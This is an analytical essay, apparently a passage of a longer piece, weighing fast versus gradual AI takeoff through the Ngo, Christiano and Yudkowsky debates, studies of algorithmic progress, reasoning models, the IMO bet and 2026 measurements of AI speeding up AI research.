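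Shah's argument is strongest when each small step towards a new idea makes an AI a little more useful. But selection for immediate usefulness can reject a method that only becomes useful later, such as neural networks, which were not very useful in 1970. Evolution may have rejected early forms of culture in the same way. Shah, who thinks people are far better than evolution at long-term optimisation, would answer that they can look ahead. People do sometimes fund research that has no immediate use.

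He also found it strange that Ngo expected more jumps from less capable developers, because deeper understanding lets people find more fundamental ideas, which can themselves cause jumps, as happened with nuclear weapons. AI Impacts supports this example by counting nuclear weapons among its ten large jumps. Ngo replied that he was thinking specifically of developers who take a long time to notice big breakthroughs while an overhang builds up. He agreed that developers incapable of breakthroughs would make jumps less likely. The worrying case is therefore a field that can find the missing idea eventually but is slow to look in the right place.

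A footnote to Ngo's post gives another reason to expect gradual progress. People can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, so an AI with serious gaps can still be very valuable. An animal has no such help and must be good at everything it needs to survive. Suppose a job consists of many equal tasks, and an AI does some of them instantly while a person does the rest. The person completes twice as many jobs if the AI can do half the tasks, ten times as many if it can do 90%, and a hundred times as many if it can do 99%. The AI becomes useful long before it can do everything, which supports Christiano's view. But its usefulness rises steeply as it gets close to doing every task, so human help smooths the early part of the rise more than the last part.

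### Do algorithmic gains grow with compute?

Experiments published since Ngo's post support his guess that compute and insight have become complements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. The team removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, these improvements cut the compute needed at this scale by less than a factor of ten.

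They then compared Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The Transformer, which dates from 2017, is the design behind today's language models, and it replaced the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimate that the switch to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between larger networks and more training data cut it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct. They conclude that algorithmic progress is less even than smooth trend lines suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design.

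Even so, the Transformer didn't cause the kind of late jump Ngo described. Researchers found it when training runs were much smaller, and its advantage grew as training compute increased. Gundlach and colleagues put that advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 levels of compute. If everyone had overlooked the design until 2023, a gain of several hundredfold could have arrived at once.

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, which makes even that gain look small. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain equals about three years of growth in compute, and a 352-fold gain about four. A ten-year jump would require a gain of more than a millionfold. So the lack of jumps of a century or more in AI is not very reassuring, because four years of progress at once would matter a great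 deal in a takeoff that Christiano expects to last only a few years.

The figures for 2023 are uncertain because the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, tiny by modern standards, and extending the trend so far turns a small error into a large one. The study also stops at methods from 2023 and measures training efficiency, not usefulness.

If an improvement helps only at large scale, it may look unimpressive in a small experiment. Some algorithms might even make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers normally test ideas in small experiments before spending heavily on them, so they could discard such an algorithm for good reasons. This is a more specific way to overlook a powerful change than the dismissal of neural networks. Gundlach and colleagues raise it as a possibility but don't identify an algorithm that developers missed this way.

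Complements can also delay progress. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. A leap in algorithms then has a limited effect until developers acquire more compute. Ngo's jump therefore depends on developers already having the compute when they find the missing idea.

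### Recent progress at Anthropic and OpenAI

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, released figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, including some that were the most capable available at the time.

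This suggests that insight can replace a good deal of compute in the final training run, which fits less neatly with Ngo's view of the two as complements. But Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Compute used for experiments helps developers find insights, so they should overlook improvements for less time. On the other hand, a company that uses smaller training runs than it can afford could scale up quickly if it found a method that needed more compute.

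It is also hard to separate the contribution of new ideas from that of growing compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses an invented example to show why the problem may be modest over short periods. A company triples its compute in a year and calculates that its new algorithms are about three times as efficient as the old ones. If it had tested the new algorithms with the old amount of compute, it would have found them 2.5 times as efficient, so most of the gain does not depend on the extra compute. Davidson guesses that companies compare their algorithms often enough to keep the distortion small, but the companies have not published the data needed to check this.

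Anthropic's figures show no single large drop in loss during 2026. Four released models, from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2, had losses of 0.250, 0.248, 0.243 and 0.237, while unreleased models reached 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. OpenAI's progress did accelerate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of its models and found that a logarithmic version of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This sevenfold acceleration is a change in the rate of improvement rather than a single jump. It also weakens a prediction in Ngo's post that language models would run short of data relatively soon, at least if he expected this to slow them down. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that scores on capability tests did not accelerate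 to the same extent, so a sharp change in one measure need not mean an equally sharp change in usefulness.

### Did reasoning models cause a jump?

Reasoning models are probably the best recent test of Ngo's worry. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models often answer better when asked to work through a problem step by step. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason in this way. The idea was simple and made a large difference, and developers took about two years to get from the prompting technique to a released model trained to use it.

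Kaplan's comparison shows how much developers had been missing. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that GPT-4o, o1 and the later reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. Yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. GPT-4.5, which had a considerably better loss of 0.876, scored only 137. So a new way of training models raised scores more than a substantial improvement in text prediction did. This is good evidence for an overhang, because models that predicted text no better than GPT-4o could already be trained to perform much better.

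o1 is weaker evidence for a jump. OpenAI released it about seven months after GPT-4o, and it scored 15.5 points higher. Anthropic's models went from 130 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 177.4 for Opus 5.5 in September 2026, or about 1.8 points a month. At that pace, a 15.5-point gain would take around nine months, so o1's gain was fast but hardly a break with the trend. The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones.

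Gundlach and colleagues cite another estimate, which equates the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At 4.1-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes a little over a year and a half. The new models also cost substantially more to run, which offsets some of the gain.

Reasoning may still have made the whole trend steeper. We can't tell from the average of 1.8 points a month, because it covers a period when developers were already adopting the method. They also found it while several companies were competing to improve their models and could copy one another quickly. The record of reasoning models doesn't rule out that developers could overlook a simple idea for ten years instead of two, and have far more compute to apply to it when they found it.

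## What the answers imply for takeoff speed

A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* was puzzled that writing the post moved Ngo only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, even though his credences imply that Christiano's reply is probably wrong. On the commenter's reading, the reply is right only if the answer to both of Ngo's questions is yes, meaning that simple changes could have made animals much better at culture and that developers will pursue every simple, powerful change to their AIs. Ngo gave these answers probabilities of 50% and 30%, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 85%. The commenter asked whether Ngo should therefore be about 85% confident in Yudkowsky's argument.

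Multiplying the credences assumes that the answers are independent. Ngo doubted this, because he couldn't define either question without relying on expectations about the other. Very clever developers might find a gradual path even if large gaps separate the useful designs, and less clever developers might make sudden progress even without such gaps, because they accumulate unused compute while waiting for an insight. Without independence, the chance that both answers are yes could be anywhere from 0 to 30%, so the chance that the reply fails is between 70% and 100%.

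Even if the reply certainly failed, that would not establish a fast takeoff. Human evolution might be a poor guide to AI for reasons Christiano never gave, as the commenter accepted. Ngo answered by laying out four levels of argument:

1. AIs will improve themselves very fast.
2. The example of humans supports this.
3. Changing selection pressures weaken that support.
4. Ngo's post weakens the argument from changing selection pressures.

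Ngo thought that each step down made it less certain that people were arguing about the right thing, and left out more of what matters. Arguments at the fourth level can do little to change anyone's mind about the first.

Even a large change of mind about Christiano's reply can have only a small effect on someone's estimate of fast takeoff. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives fast takeoff a 25% chance before considering human evolution, and would raise that to 40% if the example counted in full as evidence. If they think Christiano's reply has an even chance of cancelling the evidence, they end up at about 33%. If Ngo then persuades them that this chance is only 15%, they move to about 38%, a rise of about five points.

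### Which side does a yes on chimpanzees help?

The 85% figure also depends on what the question about animals implies, and readers disagreed about this. The commenter who calculated the figure thought that answering no would favour Yudkowsky, because if no simple change could have given chimpanzees much more culture, our ancestors must have crossed a sharp threshold, and larger neural networks will probably cross one too.

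Another commenter thought a yes answer would favour Yudkowsky, because if simple changes can transform an ape, they might also transform a neural network. On this view, a jump that needs complicated changes is less of a concern, because developers may not find them. A program far more intelligent than any person is surely possible, but that tells us little about takeoff speed.

The confusion comes partly from the word "simple". In Ngo's sense, answering yes means that animals could have developed culture gradually but evolution did not take that path. Christiano's argument depends on this. But it also means that an optimiser can miss valuable improvements for a very long time. If AI developers will do the same, answering yes supports a sudden takeoff instead.

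The commenter's 85% is too high as an estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, even on Ngo's own numbers. It is the sum of two probabilities. The first is a 35% chance, if the answers are independent, that simple changes would have worked in animals and that developers will miss some in AI. The second is a 50% chance that simple changes would not have worked in animals. In the first case, a missed improvement causes a large jump only if developers miss it for long enough for an overhang to build up. In the second, the outcome depends on whether AI has a similar threshold, which it may not, and how soon developers reach it.

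### Hanson's steeper growth

Ngo thought settling the dispute would make little difference to AI safety work, because Christiano already expects a much faster takeoff than any mainstream view implies. He suggested grouping Christiano and Yudkowsky together as believers in a fast takeoff, and comparing them with people who think AGI will "merely" move the economy onto a steeper exponential curve.

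His example was the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fitted two million years of world output with three eras of steady growth. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years once industry fully takes over. For comparison, he added an earlier era in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years.

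Hanson then calculated that if growth sped up again by the same factor as in one of these three transitions, output would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The last figure comes from dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by 144, because the move from farming to industry made growth about 144 times faster.

Three transitions are very little evidence for such a precise forecast. Another version of the model, which Hanson liked less, gives doubling times between about 18 days and 4 years. His preferred model also suggests the new era should have begun in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. In a later abstract, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

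Hanson's view is hardly more moderate than Christiano's. Suppose a new sector makes up 1% of the world economy and doubles every two weeks, while everything else grows as usual. It would catch up with the rest of the economy in about three months. World output would double within a year without first doubling over four years, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's output test. A gradual transition, like the one Hanson found between farming and industry, could still count as slow. The difference is that Hanson expects growth to settle at a new steady rate, whereas Christiano expects it to keep accelerating.

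### The 2021 conversations

In 2021 Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond to *Takeoff speeds*. On 14 September Yudkowsky commented on the essay section by section, then discussed it with Christiano. Yudkowsky accepted part of the changing selection pressures argument. Evolution had not selected either chimpanzees or humans for general usefulness, so he agreed that progress might follow a somewhat different curve if developers aimed for generality directly. But he thought Christiano had no account of what that curve would be, and had gone back to assuming smooth progress after pointing out that evolution was different.

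Yudkowsky argued that the human example shows what is possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection turned apes into humans by adding a fairly small number of genes. It favoured brains that were good at making hand axes and outwitting rivals, but those brains could also design nuclear plants. So a modest change to a mind can open up many abilities at once. He also denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have at least 10% of the effect, giving the example of chimpanzees, which do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

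This is a good reason to think that a jump is possible. It is weaker evidence that AI developers will make one, because evolution took millions of years to make the change and produced many intermediate hominids along the way. Developers will also test intermediate systems for usefulness, which evolution did not do.

The next day, Yudkowsky added a comment directly relevant to Ngo's question about developers. He thought Christiano was imagining a field without secrets, in which nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to AGI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. But inventors often succeed away from the centre of a field. The Wright brothers, for example, received a tiny share of the money spent on improving transport.

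In the previous day's discussion, Christiano had argued that large, easy improvements are more common in areas that have received little money, and he expected enormous investment in every technology relevant to AGI. He also described how AI would take over its own development. At some point it would double the whole field's speed of progress. It might double the speed again six months later, and once more three months after that. AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so he saw no reason for its doubling time to fall suddenly from a year to ten seconds. Yudkowsky had already objected, in his comments on the essay, that feedback does not work so smoothly. He compared it to a nuclear reaction, where output changes enormously when the multiplication factor goes from 0.999 to 1.001.

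Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to evolution on 4 November. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans could not travel faster than cheetahs until they were intelligent enough to build vehicles. An investor who cared only about speed would have kept improving cheetahs until very late. AI investors might similarly pay for profitable specialised systems and neglect the approach that leads to AGI. Christiano answered that the milestone to watch is when AI starts replacing people in research, which has no counterpart in the evolutionary story. He expected AI to be mediocre at research before it was great, and thought even mediocre AI would be extremely valuable years before the most powerful systems arrived.

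They also discussed EfficientZero, a new system that learned Atari video games from unusually little play, as a possible example of an overlooked idea. Yudkowsky at first thought it contradicted Christiano's view. Beth Barnes, another participant, was surprised that the AI company DeepMind had not already used the method, which seemed obvious to her and which people had discussed since about 2018. Ngo suggested that this counted against Christiano's view, because DeepMind regarded learning from little data as part of the path to AGI.

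The improvement was about fourfold, not the ten- or hundredfold that Yudkowsky had first supposed. DeepMind published a similar result almost immediately. A friend of Barnes's at DeepMind said the company had tried the idea earlier for another purpose, then ignored it for a while. Yudkowsky conceded the point to Christiano. Developers had set aside a simple, useful idea, as Ngo feared, but the gain when they returned to it was modest.

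In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, his notes from that September, Ngo starts by observing that AIs had met several of the field's "grand challenges" while being far less general than people expected. This observation fits gradual progress. If the pattern continues, AI could do a great deal of valuable research before it has anything like the general intelligence Yudkowsky describes.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

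Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet on takeoff, because Yudkowsky's distinctive predictions mostly concern the very end. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at 8%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be 16%. No money was at stake. If an AI reached gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit, since he had given that outcome twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit, since he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%.

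Yudkowsky won. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 under the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access. Google had a similar result, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

Christiano had written in advance that an AI gold at the IMO might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that he would change his mind less if the AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), both companies solved the same five of six problems, just enough for gold. These five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder.

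The bet was also a poor test of smooth progress. Christiano had pointed out that there was almost no trend to extrapolate and that few people had invested in automated proof, so surprises there were consistent with his theory. An AI reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, a year before AIs reached gold. The result shows that AI became good at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, but it is much weaker evidence that AI improves in jumps.

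### Takeoff speed in late 2026

World output is still far from meeting Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires it to double in four years. At 3% a year, it grows by about 13% in that time. Annual AI revenue would have to be far above $1 trillion to change this directly, since world output is worth more than $100 trillion a year. Yudkowsky noted in 2021 that revenue can understate AI's value because competition keeps prices down. Ordinary growth today fits either view, since even a slow takeoff can start when AI makes up only about 1% of output.

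AI research is already speeding up. METR, an outside evaluation group, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index are rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

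According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. A doubling due mostly to AI is fairly close to the point in Christiano's story where AI doubles the speed of research. But he meant the whole field, and the estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

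OpenAI's figures show research agents improving steadily but unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers how much researchers use agents and what they produce with them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

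If research consisted only of equal two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents did their share instantly, researchers would have gone from working 1.3 times as fast as they could alone to 1.85 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller. OpenAI had warned in September that bottlenecks would make overall progress lag behind such measures, and had noted that people still set priorities and judged results.

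This is close to what Christiano predicted. In 2021 he expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and much faster coding well before the most powerful AI. He also expected AI to take over research gradually. Yudkowsky said that AI replacing people at designing better robots sounded to him like the end of the world, or just before it. He also suggested that AI would be mediocre at improving itself for perhaps a month before becoming great at it. Agents have been doing a substantial part of OpenAI's research tasks for at least seven months, which fits Christiano's prediction better on this point.

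Gradual progress so far is better evidence about how takeoff begins than about how it ends, so it does not rule out the sudden ending Yudkowsky expects. His view allows useful coding tools and self-driving cars before AGI, and the decisive system could still come from a neglected line of research or cross a threshold in self-improvement. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

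The output test could also classify a gradual rise in ability as a fast takeoff. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Suppose this leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and world output first doubles within a single year starting in December 2028. For a slow takeoff, output would also have to double between December 2024 and December 2028. If it grew at 3% a year for the first two years, it would need to grow at about 37% a year for the next two. Otherwise, the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, even if each model was only a little better than the one before.

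This verdict is defensible because the world would have had little time to adapt before the most powerful AI arrived. Christiano's slow takeoff view predicted early economic change from AI as well as smooth technical progress. But economic output is an imperfect measure of influence. Regulation can delay a technology's use, and European states controlled large parts of the Americas by 1700, before industrialization sped up world economic growth.

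The same scenario could be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition, because AI's rise would have taken months or years. It would be continuous if we judged it by test scores and fast if we judged it by output. A commenter on the IMO bet said people had also confused smooth takeoff with a late arrival of AGI, because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

These conflicts are a good reason to avoid "fast" and "slow" without saying what they measure. A more informative forecast would state how long AI will take to go from doubling the speed of research to doing research without people, and how much the economy will grow in the meantime. In 2021, Christiano expected this transition to take years and the economy to grow a great deal during it, while Yudkowsky expected a much shorter transition with little effect on output.
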